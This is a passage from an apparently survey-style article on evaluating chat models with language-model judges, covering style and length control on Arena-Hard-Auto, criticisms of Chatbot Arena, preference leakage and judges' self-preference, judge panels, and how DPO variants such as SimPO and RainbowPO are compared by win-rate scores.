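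GPT-4 Turbo's own bias was smaller. On average, it ranked five OpenAI models 0.6 places higher than humans did and four Claude models one place lower. With Gemini added as a second judge, the OpenAI models averaged about half a place too low and the Claude models about half a place too high, though Claude 2.1 was three places too high. Nine models provide only weak evidence that combining judges removes self-preference. The test also groups models only by company, so it would miss a judge favouring other companies' models that learned from its outputs.

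### Style control

AlpacaEval's correction covers only length. Style control also covers headings, bold text and lists, and it adds all four to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A wins) = logistic( *β*(A) − *β*(B) + Σ *γ* · *z* )

Here *β* is a model's strength, each *z* measures how the two answers differ in one feature of style, and the matching *γ* measures how strongly that feature sways the judge. For length,

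*z* = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

before a final rescaling. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, and answers of 40 and 20 tokens by 0.33. AlpacaEval's formula depends on the absolute difference, so it treats both cases alike. The leaderboard then ranks models by *β* alone.

The researchers added an instruction about style to the prompts to test whether a model could still gain from it. Chat models use Markdown, a simple code, to format headings, bold text and lists.

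| Instruction | Llama 3.1 70B, raw | Llama, controlled | Gemini 1.5 Flash, raw | Gemini, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 | 78.6 | 75.5 |
| Give as much detail as possible | 53.5 | 39.8 | 80.0 | 71.2 |
| Use as much Markdown as possible | 44.9 | 34.9 | 74.5 | 69.3 |
| Never use Markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 | 61.7 | 62.5 |

Asking for detail raised Llama's raw score by nine points, and style control removed the whole gain. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can game the controlled score through length or Markdown. None of their simple instructions gamed it on any of three models, but a developer who trains a model on the judge's preferences has many more ways to try. The controlled score can also fall, by 13 points when Gemini avoids Markdown and by seven when Llama overuses it. As with length control, the scores don't show whether the instructions made the content worse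 or the correction is the wrong size.

Style control changes the order of the top models. *Arena-Hard-Auto* (2023), the documentation from Chatbot Arena's operators, later called LMArena, includes leaderboards from November 2024 with and without style control. OpenAI's o1-mini, whose answers averaged 1,399 tokens, ranked first without it, scoring 92.0, and fourth with it, scoring 79.3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose answers averaged 691 tokens, moved from third to first, though its score barely changed.

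### What the selection leaves out

To be selected, a prompt needs at least six of the seven qualities. A request for a love poem requires neither technical accuracy nor much problem-solving, so it can score at most 5, however hard it is to write a good one. Li and colleagues accept that their qualities may favour technical subjects. They also left out other languages and longer conversations. Arena-Hard-Auto is therefore a reasonable test for someone choosing a model to help with programming, but a poor one for someone who mostly wants help with letters.

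*WildBench* also takes its tasks from real users' conversations and prefers demanding ones, but people review every task before it enters the set. This review should catch confused or unanswerable prompts that a language model would let through, but it makes the set slower to renew, and easy renewal was one of BenchBuilder's main purposes. *WildBench* contrasts the variety of its tasks with AlpacaEval, which has about 20 requests for recipes.

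### Faults inherited from Chatbot Arena

Arena-Hard-Auto takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena and is checked against the votes of Arena users. If those users are unusual, the prompts and votes will be unusual in the same way, and the correlation between the benchmark's ranking and Arena's will stay high. One released sample of 33,000 prompts had dozens about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The WildChat experiment gives some reassurance about the prompts, since requests from another group of users produced nearly the same ranking, but it was checked against the same Arena votes.

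In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues criticized Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard used to validate Arena-Hard-Auto, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They examined two million battles among 243 models and found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants shortly before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could choose to publish only their best result. To show how luck alone can help, they entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

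LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the two scores' confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. Publishing only the best variant still turns such noise into a gain, though, and the two sides disagree more seriously about the size of that gain. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants. LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread of the variants' scores arbitrarily, and put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes come in. Part of the disagreement is probably about what to count, since picking the best of 20 variants also finds one that really is better. Even 11 points can move a model up a few places where scores are close.

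Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the critics work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. But LMArena had already criticised Meta for not making clear that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to win human votes (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, most of them without any announcement. The mix of prompts changes over time. The share in languages other than English, for example, rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. A retired model's rating is therefore based on an older mix of prompts than the ratings of models still in use. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the final order. A fixed prompt set's ranking can therefore come to agree less with Chatbot Arena's even if the prompt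 set is no worse than before.

### Training on Arena data

Arena-Hard-Auto's prompts are public, so they can leak into training data. They come without an answer key, but a developer can still train on strong models' answers to the 500 prompts. The prompts can also reach training data without anyone copying the file. Companies that run their own models for the Arena receive every prompt users send to those models, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

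Singh and colleagues tested how much such data helps. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times with the same amount of training and varied only the share of Arena data. GPT-4o judged each version's answers to the Arena-Hard-Auto prompts against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Arena data | Arena-Hard-Auto win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
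| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting, or learning the peculiarities of a test instead of a general skill. The evidence for that is weak, because practice on real requests may well make a model better at answering them, and instruction tuning often leaves MMLU scores almost unchanged. The experiment does show that a developer with plenty of Arena data has a large advantage on this test.

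LMArena replied that Arena-Hard-Auto is a static test with a language model as the judge, and is "not representative of Chatbot Arena". The objection is fair, because two tests can rank existing models alike and a change in training can still affect their scores differently. But LMArena recommends Arena-Hard-Auto in its documentation to developers who want to know how their model might do on Chatbot Arena, and many developers use it to choose between training methods.

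### Version 2

The announcement promised frequent new editions. The first full replacement came out in spring 2025. The old baseline had also become too easy to beat, as AlpacaEval's first baseline had. Anyone can read the new edition's verdicts in LMArena's *arena-hard-viewer*.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 500 from 250 topics | 500 hard prompts (253 coding, 247 mathematics), plus creative writing |
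| Baseline for the hard prompts | GPT-4 (March 2023) | o3-mini |
| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 2.5, or GPT-4.1 as an alternative |
| Style control | Optional | Part of the official score |

The main set already leaned technical in version 1 and now consists entirely of coding and mathematics prompts. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

Chatbot Arena has also had to look for harder prompts. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), its "hard" category covers about a third of all prompts. In November 2025 it added an "expert" category that covers only 5.5%.

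Individual verdicts are still unstable with newer judges. Yorke had GPT-4.1 compare the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini three times, with identical instructions and the temperature set to zero. The overall score changed by only about a point, but an average of 21.2% of the prompts had a different result (win, loss or tie) between any two runs. Because many models have similar scores, this small change was enough to move GPT-4.1 mini from 11th out of 28 in the first run to 7th in the second and back to 11th in the third.

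## Models trained on another model's outputs, and the raters who favour them

Alpaca and Vicuna were trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, and GPT-4 then judged their answers. This training can distort a comparison even when nobody cheats, because human raters may mistake a fluent answer for a correct one, and a model used as a judge may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own.

### Copying ChatGPT

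Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested how much a model can improve by training on another model's outputs in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (May 2023). They collected ChatGPT's side of about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord. They then fine-tuned three base models (GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion) on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens.

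About 70 crowdworkers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. That figure includes ties, so it isn't a win rate. The result surprised the researchers.

On tests with known answers, however, the models trained on these conversations did no better than the base models, and sometimes worse. The tests were MMLU, a set of programming tasks, and Natural Questions, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31%.

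| Training data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

For the data in the last row, ChatGPT expanded ten sample questions into 6,000 similar ones with answers of a few words. Those 6,000 answers can cover only a tiny part of the material on the test, so the models probably learned mostly to answer briefly and to draw on facts they already had. Format may also explain part of the drop in the second row, because the test accepts only exact matches and a chatty model can give the right name inside a longer sentence.

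Training on more conversations hardly changed the human ratings after the first gains, and benchmark scores stayed flat or fell. Using a better base model raised both. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that better pretraining would help open models more than additional ChatGPT answers would.

Zheng and colleagues' experiment with Vicuna's training data only partly supports this. A few thousand conversations were again enough for nearly the full MT-Bench score, but the additional conversations came with a gain of ten points on MMLU. The finding that more imitation data doesn't help on benchmarks may therefore depend on the data and the training settings.

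### Why the raters missed the errors

The imitation models had learned the style of ChatGPT's answers. Gudibande and colleagues compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on several features of style, and compared a second ChatGPT answer with the first to get a rough upper limit on similarity.

| Feature | Base LLaMA | 20 million tokens | 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
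| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

One prompt asks how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning method. ChatGPT and the imitation model both open with an overview, list the differences and end with a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct. The imitation model's answer includes the claim that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when the standard version has no critic. A crowdworker would have to know the subject or look it up to notice the error.

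The choice of prompts also made errors harder to find. The researchers had removed all programming prompts because crowdworkers could not check the answers reliably, but wrong answers to such prompts often fail visibly. Using GPT-4 as a judge did not solve the problem, because it showed the same trends as the crowdworkers, with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT. Model judges have since become much better at spotting wrong answers, so a current one would probably catch more of these mistakes.

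### Preference leakage

A judge may also overrate a model because that model learned from the judge's own outputs, or from those of a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, gave the problem its name and described three ways in which the judge can be related to the model that wrote the training data:

- They are the same model.
- One descends from the other, through further training or by learning from its outputs.
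- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

The main experiment tested the first case. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers to make three "student" models, and did the same with Qwen2.5-14B. They used base versions of both because the chat versions might already have learned from other models. The three teachers then judged the students' answers to the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard prompts.

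Here are the verdicts on two of the Mistral students on AlpacaEval 2:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each judge prefers its own student. To turn this into one number, the researchers take each student's win rate from its own teacher and work out how far it lies above the average of the two judges:

GPT-4o's student: (55.1 − 45.95) / 45.95 = 19.9%

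Gemini's student: (63.2 − 54.05) / 54.05 = 16.9%

The preference leakage score is the mean of the two, 18.4%. Changing the judge moves the win rate by 18.3 points here. The score roughly equals that shift when the students are about equally good and there are no ties.

| Teachers, also the judges | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
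| GPT-4o and Gemini | 18.4% | 28.7% | 18.6% | 37.1% |
| Llama and Gemini | 19.8% | 13.1% | 18.4% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | 1.4% | −1.5% | 2.3% | 1.0% |

The effect is large whenever Gemini is one of the pair and close to zero when GPT-4o is paired with Llama, so using the same model as teacher and judge does not always produce a measurable bias. The score also doesn't show which judge is biased. If GPT-4o had judged perfectly and only Gemini had been biased, both lines of the calculation would still be positive. The researchers therefore had three people compare the answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to these people's votes, Gemini favoured its students most, GPT-4o less and Llama least.

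The bias shrinks as the judge becomes less closely related to the teacher. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score averaged over both benchmarks was 23.6% with the teachers as judges, 8.9% with close relatives (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and 2.8% with older relatives (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro). When the training data came from a model that had itself learned from the judge, the score was still about 20%, so the preference can pass through an intermediate model.

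Leakage also depends on what the teacher supplies. In another trial, the score was 5.2% when the students first learned from human-written data and the teachers only chose between pairs of existing answers for DPO. A data set such as UltraFeedback, which contains GPT-4's ratings of many models' answers, should therefore leak less than answers GPT-4 wrote itself. When the researchers mixed one teacher's answers with other data, the score rose with the teacher's share, and they found no safe threshold.

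Evidence from public leaderboards is limited. Li and colleagues report that three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2 than on Chatbot Arena, but with only three models, a difference of that size could easily have other causes.

### Does a judge recognise its own writing?

One explanation for such favouritism is that a judge recognises its own text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate at telling its own news summaries from those by two other models and by people. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to alter this ability, the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. They also labelled each pair of summaries with their sources, then swapped the labels. On one of two news datasets, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched their preference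 to the summary now labelled as their own.

Recognition can't be the whole explanation, because judges also favour students whose writing they can't identify. Li and colleagues showed the judges pairs of answers and asked which one came from their student. GPT-4o was right 52% of the time, Gemini 44% and Llama 30%, where guessing would give 50%. The answers still carried traces of the teacher, since a small classifier trained to identify the student picked the right one out of three 82% of the time.

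The traces are partly stylistic. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep the content, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting lowered it to 9.8%. A judge can therefore favour its student by giving higher scores to text that resembles its own, without identifying the author.

### When a judge is right to prefer itself

A strong model often writes the better answer, so it can prefer its own answers without being biased. To separate justified preference from bias, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models choose between their own answers and those of seven others on mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. They looked at cases where exactly one answer was correct.

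When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer in mathematics, it was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own in 86% of cases. Both figures can be true because the second situation is rare. Suppose exactly one answer is correct on each of 100 problems, and the judge's own answer is the correct one on 96. If the judge chooses its own answer on all 96 and on three of the other four, 96 of its 99 votes for itself (97%) are correct, even though it chose its own answer on three of the four problems it got wrong.

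Even the 86% may not be favouritism, because a model that can't solve a problem may find any wrong solution convincing, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this. It took problems on which the judge's own answer had lost to a better one, replaced the judge's answer with another model's losing answer, and asked the judge again. Only the difference between the two results counts as self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, this control removed about 90% of the apparent bias.

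The remaining 10% is unevenly spread. These are some of the results on AlpacaEval's instructions, where a majority of three other models decided which answer was worse:

| Judge | Mean probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
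| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

In the first column, the smallest Qwen model looks the most biased of its family, but it was evidently close to guessing. The larger Qwen models choose their own worse answers less often, but a larger share of those choices reflects real self-preference. On news summaries, the task Panickssery and colleagues based their claim on, the control reversed the result for GPT-4, which was 18 to 23 points less likely to choose a worse summary when it was its own than when it was another model's. This weakens the original case, although the comparison rests on 163 summaries and GPT-5 decided which were worse.

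### What the 2026 studies add

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour answers from their own model family, using 194 prompts from MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and WildBench. Judges from four open families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared answers from all four, but no judge saw its own answers.

Awuni and colleagues measured each judge's bias towards its own model family by comparing its support for that family's answers with the other judges' support for the same answers. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% support and the other three judges gave them 42.1%, a difference of 7.6 points. Qwen's difference was also 7.6 points. The average over the four families was 6.7 points, ranging from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, and the effect remained when the researchers accounted for human verdicts on quality. Comparing a judge's support for its own family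 with its support for the other families would mix bias with quality. Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, so that measure makes Qwen look heavily biased, at 16 points, and Yi unbiased.

A difference of 6.7 points is large for a leaderboard. Among the top ten models on AlpacaEval 2 in May 2026, the median gap between adjacently ranked models was about one point. These are different quantities, so the comparison shows only their relative scale.

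Familiarity seems to explain much of judges' preference for text from their own model family. On average, a judge assigned each token of its own family's text about twice the probability it assigned to tokens of other families' text, and accounting for this shrank the estimated family effect by 61%. This evidence is correlational, since more predictable text may also be better and nobody in this study varied one while holding the other fixed.

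Removing written style altogether gives a different result. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each picked 20 ready-made story elements from a list of 200 and then rated one another's selections. The choices differed between models, but there was no prose to recognise or like. After the researchers excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks and controlled for the quality of the selections, self-preference on the overall score was practically zero. This fits the view that style accounts for most of the bias, although rating a list of story elements is very different from rating a chat answer.

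Calling a selection "your own" instead of another model's raised its average mark by about 0.4 on a seven-point scale, whoever had made it. Fixed prompt sets normally hide the models' names, which avoids this effect but not the others. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing the names reduced this bias by about 8%, so hiding them offers little protection against it.

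### A judge from another family

The simplest remedy is to choose a judge that has no connection with any of the models being compared. This removes the most direct kind of bias and costs nothing extra. But it is hard to know which models are connected, because most developers don't publish their training data. Developers also reuse open data sets, so a model may have been trained indirectly on the judge's outputs.

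Unrelated judges can also share preferences. Soumik, for example, found a strong preference for formatted answers in judges from Google, Anthropic and Meta. A student model that learned heavy formatting from one company's model could therefore score higher with another company's judge too.

Evaluators can correct a related judge instead of replacing it. Li and colleagues took human-judged comparisons in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT outputs, and measured how much more often GPT-4 erred in favour of that model than against it. The difference was 17.8 points. Warning GPT-4 to be impartial did not help (18.3), and having it reason step by step helped a little (15.6). Estimating the bias from similar comparisons and subtracting it reduced the difference to 7.3. But estimating the bias requires human ratings, which the judge was supposed to make unnecessary.

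### Panels of judges

Another remedy is to let several judges vote. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) found that a panel of smaller models from different families did better than one large judge across six data sets. The panel also showed less bias towards its members' own answers and cost less than a seventh as much.

A panel can cancel family favouritism only if it is balanced, with members that favour different candidates. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of outcomes differed between their balanced panel of four and panels in which one judge was related to one of the two candidates. A model with no related judge on the panel is also still at a disadvantage. If each judge gives its own family 6.7 extra points and the panel averages four judges, a model with one related judge gains about 1.7 points over a model with none.

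Voting helps much less against mistakes that the judges share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority of 100 human annotators as the right answer. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of *r*, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. With nine judges and a measured correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

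Choosing one judge per model family did not help. The three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would almost never be unanimously wrong.

The panel also did not clearly outperform its best member. The two scored about the same on one set of sentences (72.0% for the panel, 71.8% for the judge), but the panel scored lower on another set (77.7% against 84.2%) and on pairs of chat answers from RewardBench, a test for reward models (92.7% against 95.5%). The comparison is a little unfair to panels, because identifying the best judge requires the right answers. It also doesn't contradict Verga and colleagues, whose large judge was not necessarily the best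 one available.

Adding more judges does not solve this problem. On the same kind of task, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 judges were still worth only about two votes by this measure. Careful selection helped somewhat. Replacing at most two members of a panel of five or seven with individually weaker judges that made different mistakes raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. All these tasks have a fixed set of possible verdicts, and judges' errors may be either more or less correlated when they compare travel posts.

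### Answers that a program can check

Automatic checks that run a model's code or compare its result with a known solution give no credit for style. Such checks showed that the imitation models were weaker than their high ratings from both crowdworkers and GPT-4 suggested. The checks can make mistakes, such as rejecting a correct answer in an unexpected form, but these are usually easy to find and fix.

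Questions that a program can mark are available mostly where they are least needed. When Li and colleagues sorted their results by type of question, preference leakage was smallest in mathematics, where answers can be checked automatically, and larger in writing, where they can't. A researcher can still use checkable questions alongside open-ended ones. If a new training method raises the win rate but leaves accuracy in mathematics, code and facts unchanged, the model may have learned to explain things better, or it may only have learned to write more like the judge. The checkable scores can't distinguish between these, so someone has to read the answers.

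## Preference-optimisation papers that rank methods by these scores

Since DPO appeared in 2023, researchers have proposed more than 20 variants of it. Many of their papers rely mainly on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench to show that the new method beats DPO, often by a few points. Readers can't tell from the win rate whether the method gained those points because its answers are better, the judge likes their style, or its developers tried more settings for it than for DPO.

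Other tests can help tell these explanations apart. If the answers are better, they should also win with human voters and a different judge, and the model shouldn't become less accurate on tasks that a program can check. A gain from wordiness should shrink once the test corrects for length, and one from tuning should shrink when DPO is given as many tuning runs. SimPO is a good example because its paper is unusually detailed and several groups have rerun the method.

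### How SimPO differs from DPO

Both methods learn from prompts with a winning answer *w* and a losing answer *l*. For each pair, training tries to lower a loss:

DPO: −log logistic( *β* log[π(*w*)/π_ref(*w*)] − *β* log[π(*l*)/π_ref(*l*)] )

SimPO: −log logistic( (*β*/|*w*|) log π(*w*) − (*β*/|*l*|) log π(*l*) − *γ* )

Here π(*w*) is the probability the model assigns to the whole winning answer, π_ref(*w*) is the probability a frozen copy of the starting model assigns to it, and |*w*| is the answer's length in tokens. The constant *β* sets how much a given difference counts.

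Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, made three changes to DPO. They dropped the frozen copy of the model, which cut training time by about 20%, divided each answer's log probability by its length to get an average per token, and added a margin, *γ*, by which the winning answer should lead. They argued that a chat model generates text from its own probabilities, without using the ratio to a frozen copy. After DPO training, the winning answer had the higher average log probability in only about half of the training pairs.

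"SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward" compares SimPO with DPO and seven other methods in four setups, two with Llama-3-8B and two with Mistral-7B. In the "base" setups, the researchers fine-tuned the base model on the UltraChat conversations, then trained it on UltraFeedback's preference pairs. In the "instruct" setups, they started from the developer's finished chat model, had it write five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and used a small ranking model to pick the best and worst.

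| Setup | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: DPO | SimPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | SimPO | MT-Bench: DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 10.4 | 16.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Mistral, instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 16.3 | 21.0 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3, base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 15.9 | 23.4 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3, instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 32.6 | 33.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

SimPO had the best length-controlled win rate of the nine methods in all four setups. Six methods, including IPO, KTO and ORPO, did worse than DPO on this measure in every setup. Meng and colleagues remark that many variants have no advantage over standard DPO, so their comparison already did not reproduce the order in earlier papers.

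### Where the three sets disagree

MT-Bench barely separates the methods. Meng and colleagues put its small differences down to chance, given 80 questions and marks for single answers.

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard do separate the nine methods, but not always in the same order. In the Llama instruct setup, the two sets' rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.92. In the Mistral instruct setup it is −0.1, so the rankings are practically unrelated. In that setup, R-DPO, a version of DPO with a length penalty, comes second on AlpacaEval 2 and last on Arena-Hard, while CPO comes eighth and first.

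Length probably explains most of this. CPO's answers were 50% longer than SimPO's on average, and Arena-Hard had no length correction at the time. CPO ranked second on AlpacaEval's raw win rate. A paper that reported only Arena-Hard could have presented CPO as the best method for this model and R-DPO as the worst.

Results were less favourable on tests with checkable answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3's instruct version scored 68.7% before preference training, 49.8% after DPO and 50.7% after SimPO. MMLU scores hardly changed, and scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 51.7% to 59.0% after DPO and 60.7% after SimPO. Meng and colleagues suggest that the training data, the settings or a mismatched chat template may have caused the drop in mathematics. Preference training may well have made the answers more pleasant to read, but it didn't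 make the model better in general, since its GSM8K score fell by at least 18 points with either method.

The SimPO paper also reports results for Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, trained with SimPO on its own answers as ranked by a stronger model. Training raised its length-controlled win rate from 51.1% to 72.4%, 17 points above the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and its Chatbot Arena rank from 36th to 25th. The Arena result is good evidence that the training produced answers people prefer, but 25th place is much less impressive than a 17-point lead over GPT-4 Turbo. It also doesn't show that SimPO beats DPO, because the comparison is with the model before this training.

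### Why dividing by length matters

Suppose the winning answer has 200 tokens and the losing one 100, and training raises the log probability of every token in both by 0.01. Then log π(*w*) rises by 2 and log π(*l*) by only 1, so DPO's loss falls even though the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. If winners in the training data are usually longer, DPO can reduce its loss just by making long answers more probable. In SimPO, the average log probability per token rises by 0.01 for both answers, so the gap between the two averages stays the same.

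The frozen copy partly protects DPO because it cancels the low total probability that any long answer has at the start of training. SimPO has no frozen copy, so it depends on dividing by length. When Meng and colleagues removed that division, the Mistral base model produced long, repetitive text, and its length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. The raw win rate also fell, so the judge didn't favour these long, repetitive answers.

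SimPO's scores still show length effects. In three of the four setups, its lead over DPO is larger on the raw win rate than on the length-controlled one, and in the Mistral instruct setup the correction cuts the lead from 9.9 points to 5.3. SimPO's controlled win rate in that setup is also lower than its raw one, 32.1% against 34.8%, although Meng and colleagues argue that SimPO hardly exploits length because its controlled rate is always higher. Their argument would be weak even if that were true, because the correction compares SimPO's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, not with DPO's.

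### RainbowPO: the components one at a time

SimPO and most of its rivals each change several things at once. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) broke more than ten methods down into seven components and tested them separately. They used one model (Llama-3-8B-Instruct), one set of prompts and one training program, and tuned the settings as they went. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B judged the answers to AlpacaEval's instructions. The table shows the change in win rate, averaged over both judges and over raw and length-controlled scores.

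| Component | Added to DPO | Added to DPO with length normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Length normalisation | +1.76 | – |
| Contextual scaling (weights each pair by how predictable its text is) | +0.16 | +0.35 |
| Rejection sampling (a different way to choose training pairs) | +0.09 | −0.93 |
| Mixed reference | +0.04 | +1.59 |
| Margin | −0.74 | −0.51 |
| Squared loss, from IPO | −1.21 | – |
| Extra imitation of the winning answer | – | −2.26 |

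Most of these changes are about as small as the sampling error. Length normalisation is the only component that clearly helped by itself. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, it shortened the answers from 2,169 characters to 1,942 and raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.4 points, but it raised the raw win rate by only 0.1. Nearly all the gain came from the length correction, so a paper that reported only raw win rates would have shown almost no benefit.

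The margin had helped SimPO but not DPO. Zhao and colleagues explain this by showing that SimPO's margin acts as an imaginary reference model that scores every winning answer above the losing one by the same amount. DPO already has a real reference model and gains nothing from a second. The paper's "mixed reference" combines the real and imaginary models, and its method, RainbowPO, adds length normalisation and contextual scaling.

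They also trained DPO and SimPO for longer and adjusted the settings of both. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| SimPO's lead over DPO, in points | Length-controlled | Raw |
|---|---|---|
| One epoch, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| One epoch, Llama 3 70B as judge | 6.5 | 0.2 |
| Three epochs, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| Three epochs, Llama 3 70B as judge | 0.8 | −1.7 |

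Further training improved DPO's score a lot but SimPO's only a little. A researcher who trained both for one epoch would have reported a ten-point lead for SimPO, half of which disappears when DPO is trained for two more epochs. The remaining lead is mostly due to length, since after three epochs SimPO's answers were 19% shorter than DPO's and won about as often. Many users would consider that a real advantage, though a smaller one than "outperforms DPO by ten points" suggests.

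### More tries for the new method

Meng and colleagues warn that earlier papers may have tuned their baselines too little, and they tuned every method in their comparison. But the ranges they list allow 48 hyperparameter combinations for SimPO (two values of *β*, six of *γ* and four learning rates) and only 12 for DPO (three values of *β* and four learning rates).

Luck can't explain much of SimPO's lead. If all settings were equally good and each score had an independent random error, the best of 48 scores would on average be 2.2 standard errors too high, and the best of 12 would be 1.6 too high. The standard error of a controlled win rate is about 0.8 points here, so the extra tries would add roughly half a point to SimPO's lead. The larger worry is that SimPO's wider search may have found settings that really are better, and that DPO would have gained from an equally wide search.

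SimPO needs the search. The best margins in the four setups were 0.3, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.6, with no obvious pattern, and two of these are at the ends of the search range. *ξ-DPO* (2026) analyses why *β* and *γ* are hard to set, and replaces them with a single number calculated from the training data.

The prompts researchers use to choose the settings also matter. Zhao and colleagues chose the temperature for rejection sampling by "downstream task performance", and AlpacaEval 2 was the only test they ran. They settled on three epochs after one, two, three and four had scored 46.4%, 50.9%, 51.7% and 50.6% on it. RainbowPO's headline figure is that 51.7%, so it partly results from picking the highest of several scores on the same 805 instructions. Tuning can also matter more than the algorithm. In the one-epoch comparison with other methods, RainbowPO scored 48.1% instead of 46.4%, presumably because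 the researchers had chosen settings for that length of training. SimPO scored 48.0% in the same comparison, only 0.1 points lower.

Researchers can avoid tuning their methods to AlpacaEval with little extra work. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) chose settings for DPO and PPO by their win rate on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, without looking at AlpacaEval scores. It also repeated its controlled runs with three random seeds.

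### Style Outweighs Substance

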